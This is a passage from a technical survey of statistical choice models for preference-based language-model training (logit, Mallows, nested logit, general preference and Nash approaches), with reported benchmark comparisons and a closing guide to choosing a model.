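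For example, suppose three responses are equally good and have equally variable normal noise. Every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations are, so only picks from the slate of three can distinguish the following cases. The third response gets 33% of those picks if all the noise is independent, 42% if the noise of the first two has a correlation of 0.75, and close to 50% if that correlation is nearly 1. The nested logit with a correlation of 0.75 gives 41%, so the choice between normal and Gumbel noise hardly matters here.

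*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a similar result, that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise preferences. Under other assumptions, linking several choices by the same person can also help, as the results on mixed logit showed.

### Mallows models: an order without a scale

Mallows models rank responses without assigning them utilities. They assume that each prompt has a central ranking, and that each choice comes from a random variation on it. A ranking at distance $d$ from the central one has probability proportional to $\phi^d$, where $\phi$ is a dispersion parameter between 0 and 1. When $\phi$ is small, people nearly always follow the central ranking.

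Finding the probability of a pick normally means adding up every ranking that puts that response ahead of the rest of the slate, and ten responses have 3.6 million rankings. Tang and Feng avoid this with a particular distance, the reverse major index, which gives

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{d_i}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of responses in the slate that the central ranking places above $i$. With $\phi = 0.5$, four responses get 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07.

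This model violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Removing the second response from the slate of four lowers the odds of the first against the third from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. These odds depend only on how many responses are ranked between the two, not on how similar any of the responses are. The model therefore makes the same mistake with near-duplicates as the logit, and puts the minority's answer first in the earlier example with picks of 30, 30 and 40.

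In pairs, the model gives the better response the same probability however large its lead is. With $\phi = 0.5$, people would pick an excellent answer over a good one 67% of the time, and over gibberish also 67% of the time. That is an implausible description of readers, but it leads to a training loss that tolerates wrong labels. In the notation used earlier for direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a slate in which response $w$ won is

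$$L = -\ln\phi(x) \sum_{j \neq w} \frac{1}{1+e^{h_w-h_j}}$$

The exact Mallows loss counts how many responses score above the winner. Tang and Feng replace that count with a smooth curve, because a count has no useful gradient. With the curve, a pair influences training most when its two scores are close. In ordinary DPO, a mistaken click on an easy pair has a much larger effect than a correct one, but with the smoothed Mallows loss both have the same small effect.

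Tang and Feng calculate the dispersion $\phi(x)$ from how uncertain the language model is about each next word, not from people's choices. They use it to give more weight to prompts where the model is less uncertain.

### The Ranked Choice Preference Optimization experiments

Tang and Feng compared the logit and Mallows losses in their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. They trained three open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Each model wrote five responses per prompt, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored and ranked them. The pairwise methods trained on the best and worst of the five. The slate methods used either the single best of the five or the top two in order.

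An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on three sets of prompts. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, and the UltraFeedback test set has 1,961 prompts. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate corrected for length. The table gives win rates in per cent for Llama. SimPO is a pairwise method similar to DPO that scores responses by their average log-probability per token.

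| Method | Choices used | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| DPO | Best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| SimPO | Best and worst | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| Mallows | Best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Logit | Best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
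| Mallows | Best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Logit | Top two of five | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

On raw win rates, both slate losses beat the pairwise baselines, and Mallows did somewhat better than the logit. After correction for length, the advantage mostly disappears, with SimPO scoring highest and DPO matching the logit. The slate methods' gains on AlpacaEval 2 may therefore come largely from longer answers. The earlier comparison, in which the logit ranking loss clearly beat DPO, used DPO on all the pairs implied by the top two, which is a much weaker baseline than DPO on the best and worst.

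For the other two models, Gemma and Mistral, Tang and Feng report only the Mallows loss with the top two. On Gemma, it scored 55.6% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, against 58.0% for DPO, and 60.9% on Arena-Hard, against 59.9%. On Mistral, it led clearly on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6% against 23.3%), but its 16.9% on Arena-Hard was about the same as DPO's 16.8% and below SimPO's 19.3%.

The lead also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, the Llama model trained with Mallows on the top two had a win rate of 25.8%, compared with 25.9% for DPO, 27.2% for SimPO and about 25% for the two logit versions. For Gemma, Mallows still led by 51.0% to 49.4%, but the intervals overlapped.

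More detailed feedback helped only up to a point. With the Mallows loss, the raw AlpacaEval 2 score was 53.0% with the top two of five, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four. Training took 1.5 hours on pairs, 3.5 hours on slates of five, and 11.5 hours on top-two rankings split into all their pairs.

These scores don't show which formula better describes how people choose, because a reward model made every training choice. It gave each response one score and ranked by it, so its rankings were always consistent, never depended on the rest of the slate and never treated paraphrases as equal. The data therefore contained neither the randomness that both choice models assume nor any violation of IIA. A higher benchmark score means that training on these rankings with a given loss produced answers that an AI judge preferred, perhaps because the loss limits the influence of extreme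 examples. To compare the formulas as models of choice, one would fit both to human picks and see which gives held-out picks the higher probability.

### Utilities that depend on the slate

To reproduce an attraction effect, a model needs utilities that change with the slate. One construction from Pfannschmidt and colleagues adds to each response's own utility the average effect of its neighbours:

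$$U(i, S) = U_0(i) + \frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{j \neq i} U_1(i,j)$$

The term $U_1(i,j)$ measures how much the presence of $j$ adds to the utility of $i$. In the paper's example, response $a$ has a utility of 0.1 on its own and gains 0.6 from $b$, 0.4 from $c$ and nothing from $d$. Response $b$ has a utility of 0.2 on its own and gains nothing from $a$, 0.6 from $c$ and 0.7 from $d$. A response's total utility is its own utility plus the average of its gains from the other responses shown. When $a$ and $b$ are shown with $c$, the totals are 0.60 for $a$ and 0.50 for $b$. When $d$ replaces $c$, they are 0.40 and 0.55, so $b$ now ranks above $a$. If these totals go into the logit formula, the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ fall from 1.11 to 0.86.

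A second method averages the embeddings of all the responses in the slate, then uses a neural network to score each response together with that average. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, show that the computation needed for a prediction grows in proportion to the size of the slate with this method, and in proportion to the square of that size when the network evaluates every pair of responses. The difference is small for slates of four.

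The greater drawback of these models is how much data they need. A model with no restrictions on slate effects needs 17 free probabilities to describe choices from every slate that can be formed from four responses, while the logit needs 3. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the analyst limit the complexity of these effects, for instance by allowing single neighbours to affect a response but not combinations of them. Learning even these simpler effects requires slates that mix responses in many different ways.

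A chatbot's user normally sees one answer, so the developer would like to know the utility a response has with no neighbours. The developer could use $U_0$ and treat the slate effects as a distortion to remove, like an advantage from screen position. But the data don't determine how to divide utility between $U_0$ and $U_1$. If a response gains 0.3 from every neighbour, the analyst can add 0.3 to its $U_0$ and subtract it from each $U_1$, and the model will fit equally well.

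*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) trains a reward model to read a whole slate of candidate responses and rank them. Comparing the responses helps the model grade them more accurately, but it doesn't learn how a slate affects people, because its training rankings come from correctness checks, an ordinary reward model and a stronger language model.

### Pairwise preferences with no utility

When every slate has two responses, a slate-dependent utility can produce any set of pairwise probabilities, including cyclic ones, so the analyst may as well model the pairwise log-odds directly. Lee and Chen treat the log-odds as a table with a row and a column for each item, in which the entry for $j$ against $i$ is minus the entry for $i$ against $j$. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which each entry is a difference of two utilities. Their method allows other tables but penalises complicated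 ones, and the fitting problem stays convex. The fitted table doesn't define an overall ranking, and since it covers only items in the data, it can't predict preferences between new texts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, extend the idea to new responses with a general preference model. A neural network gives each response several numbers where a reward model gives one. In the simplest version there are two, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds of $i$ against $j$ are

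$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

If $b$ is 1 for every response, the log-odds are $a_i - a_j$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But if three responses lie on a circle of radius 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time, forming a cycle. The network processes each response once, so ten responses take ten passes. Earlier models that processed responses in pairs needed one pass per pair, or 45 for ten responses.

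*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a limitation of the two-number version. A response beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and three responses that form a cycle never fit in a half-circle. No fourth response can therefore beat all three, however good it is, and gibberish cannot lose to all three. Using more numbers per response helps, but with any fixed number of them, some cycles remain too complex to represent. Huang and colleagues solve this by adding an ordinary utility difference back in. Their hybrid resembles the split into a ranking part and a cyclic part used in the tests for cycles.

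The table gives percentage accuracy on two benchmarks for reward models. It shows the best of the model sizes each team tried, which slightly favours the newer models.

| Benchmark | Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
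| RewardBench 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The gains are small for the larger model, and cycles can't explain them, because each RewardBench item is a single pair with one designated winner, which a utility could always fit. The extra numbers may instead help by making the network easier to train. On datasets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, the general preference model was right every time, while Bradley–Terry was right between 50% and 63% of the time. This confirms that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that human choices contain many.

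Language models trained with these preference models gave mixed results. After three rounds of training with the 2-billion-parameter versions, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 45.6% with the general preference model and 42.1% with Bradley–Terry. After correcting for length, the general preference model had the lower rate, 36.1% compared with 40.0%, because training with it had led to longer answers.

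A model based on utilities can sometimes account for cyclic choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fit cyclic choices with a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own consistent order. The choosers were language models, but the same explanation would apply to a group of people who are each consistent but disagree with one another.

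### Losing the single score

Nested logit and probit still give each response a utility, and the Mallows loss still trains a score. Slate-dependent and general preference models don't give each response a single score to train towards. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 67% of the time. C then wins 67% of comparisons with a model that always answers A, but only 33% with one that always answers B, so how good C is depends on which response it is compared with.

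Nash learning from human feedback makes the opponent part of the training objective. As Zeng and colleagues describe, it first fits a preference model by maximum likelihood and then looks for an equilibrium:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states that no single-output rival can beat the resulting language model more than half the time.

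*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that finding an equilibrium is harder than maximizing a score, because the opponent improves too, and that few theoretical results exist on learning such equilibria from feedback. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that one method converges quickly if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This condition seldom holds for natural language, because an equilibrium gives no probability to a response that loses to all the others.

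In practice, developers often go back to giving each response a single score. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda et al., 2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, which in theory rewards each response by its expected win rate against the current model. The practical version samples several responses, adds one from a stronger teacher model, has an AI rate each of them, and applies the DPO loss to pairs with clearly different ratings. One rating per response can't represent a cycle, so this version doesn't test the idea that motivated the method.

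Tsai and colleagues' method raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% over three rounds, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o was the teacher, the rater and the final judge, and each result comes from a single run. In separate runs, scores were 6 to 10 points lower when they removed the teacher's answers, stopped reusing earlier pairs or accepted only pairs that the teacher had won. How they built the pairs therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

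### When the logit is good enough

The logit is still reasonable for many datasets. In simple settings its log-likelihood is concave, which makes it easy to fit, and it needs relatively few observed choices. Suppose people compare ten roughly equal responses, with 20 comparisons of each of the 45 pairs. Estimating each pair separately gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points in each win probability. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons together reduces it to about 5 points.

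Pooling adds some error if the model is wrong. In the Arena data, the typical misfit was about two percentage points. With a misfit of that size, separate estimates for each pair of ten responses would become more accurate than pooled ones only after about 500 comparisons per pair, or 22,500 in total, which few prompts will ever receive.

A developer who uses only pairs and ordinary DPO also avoids the failures that Xu and colleagues found with larger slates and with log-probability as utility. Disagreements between people and unbalanced numbers of near-duplicates can still distort the utilities.

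If a test does find a substantial misfit, the pattern of the failure points to a replacement.

| What the data show | Model to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A near-duplicate takes its picks mainly from its twin | Nested logit | A grouping of the responses, and slates with and without near-duplicates |
| Responses resemble each other in several overlapping ways | Multinomial probit, with correlations based on measured similarity | Slates of three or more, and simulation to fit the model |
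| People differ consistently, and their pooled odds change between slates | Mixed logit | Several choices from each person |
| A flawed response raises the share of a better version of it | Slate-dependent utility | Many randomly varied slates, and a rule for separating a response's own utility from slate effects |
| Repeated pairs form large cycles | Mixed logit if each person is consistent, otherwise a general preference model | Many comparisons of the same responses and, without utilities, an opponent to train against |
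| Many labels on easy pairs are wrong | Mallows loss | A use that needs only the order of responses, not probabilities |
| All the predicted gaps are too large or too small by one factor | Logit with rescaled utilities | A held-out set of choices to estimate the factor |
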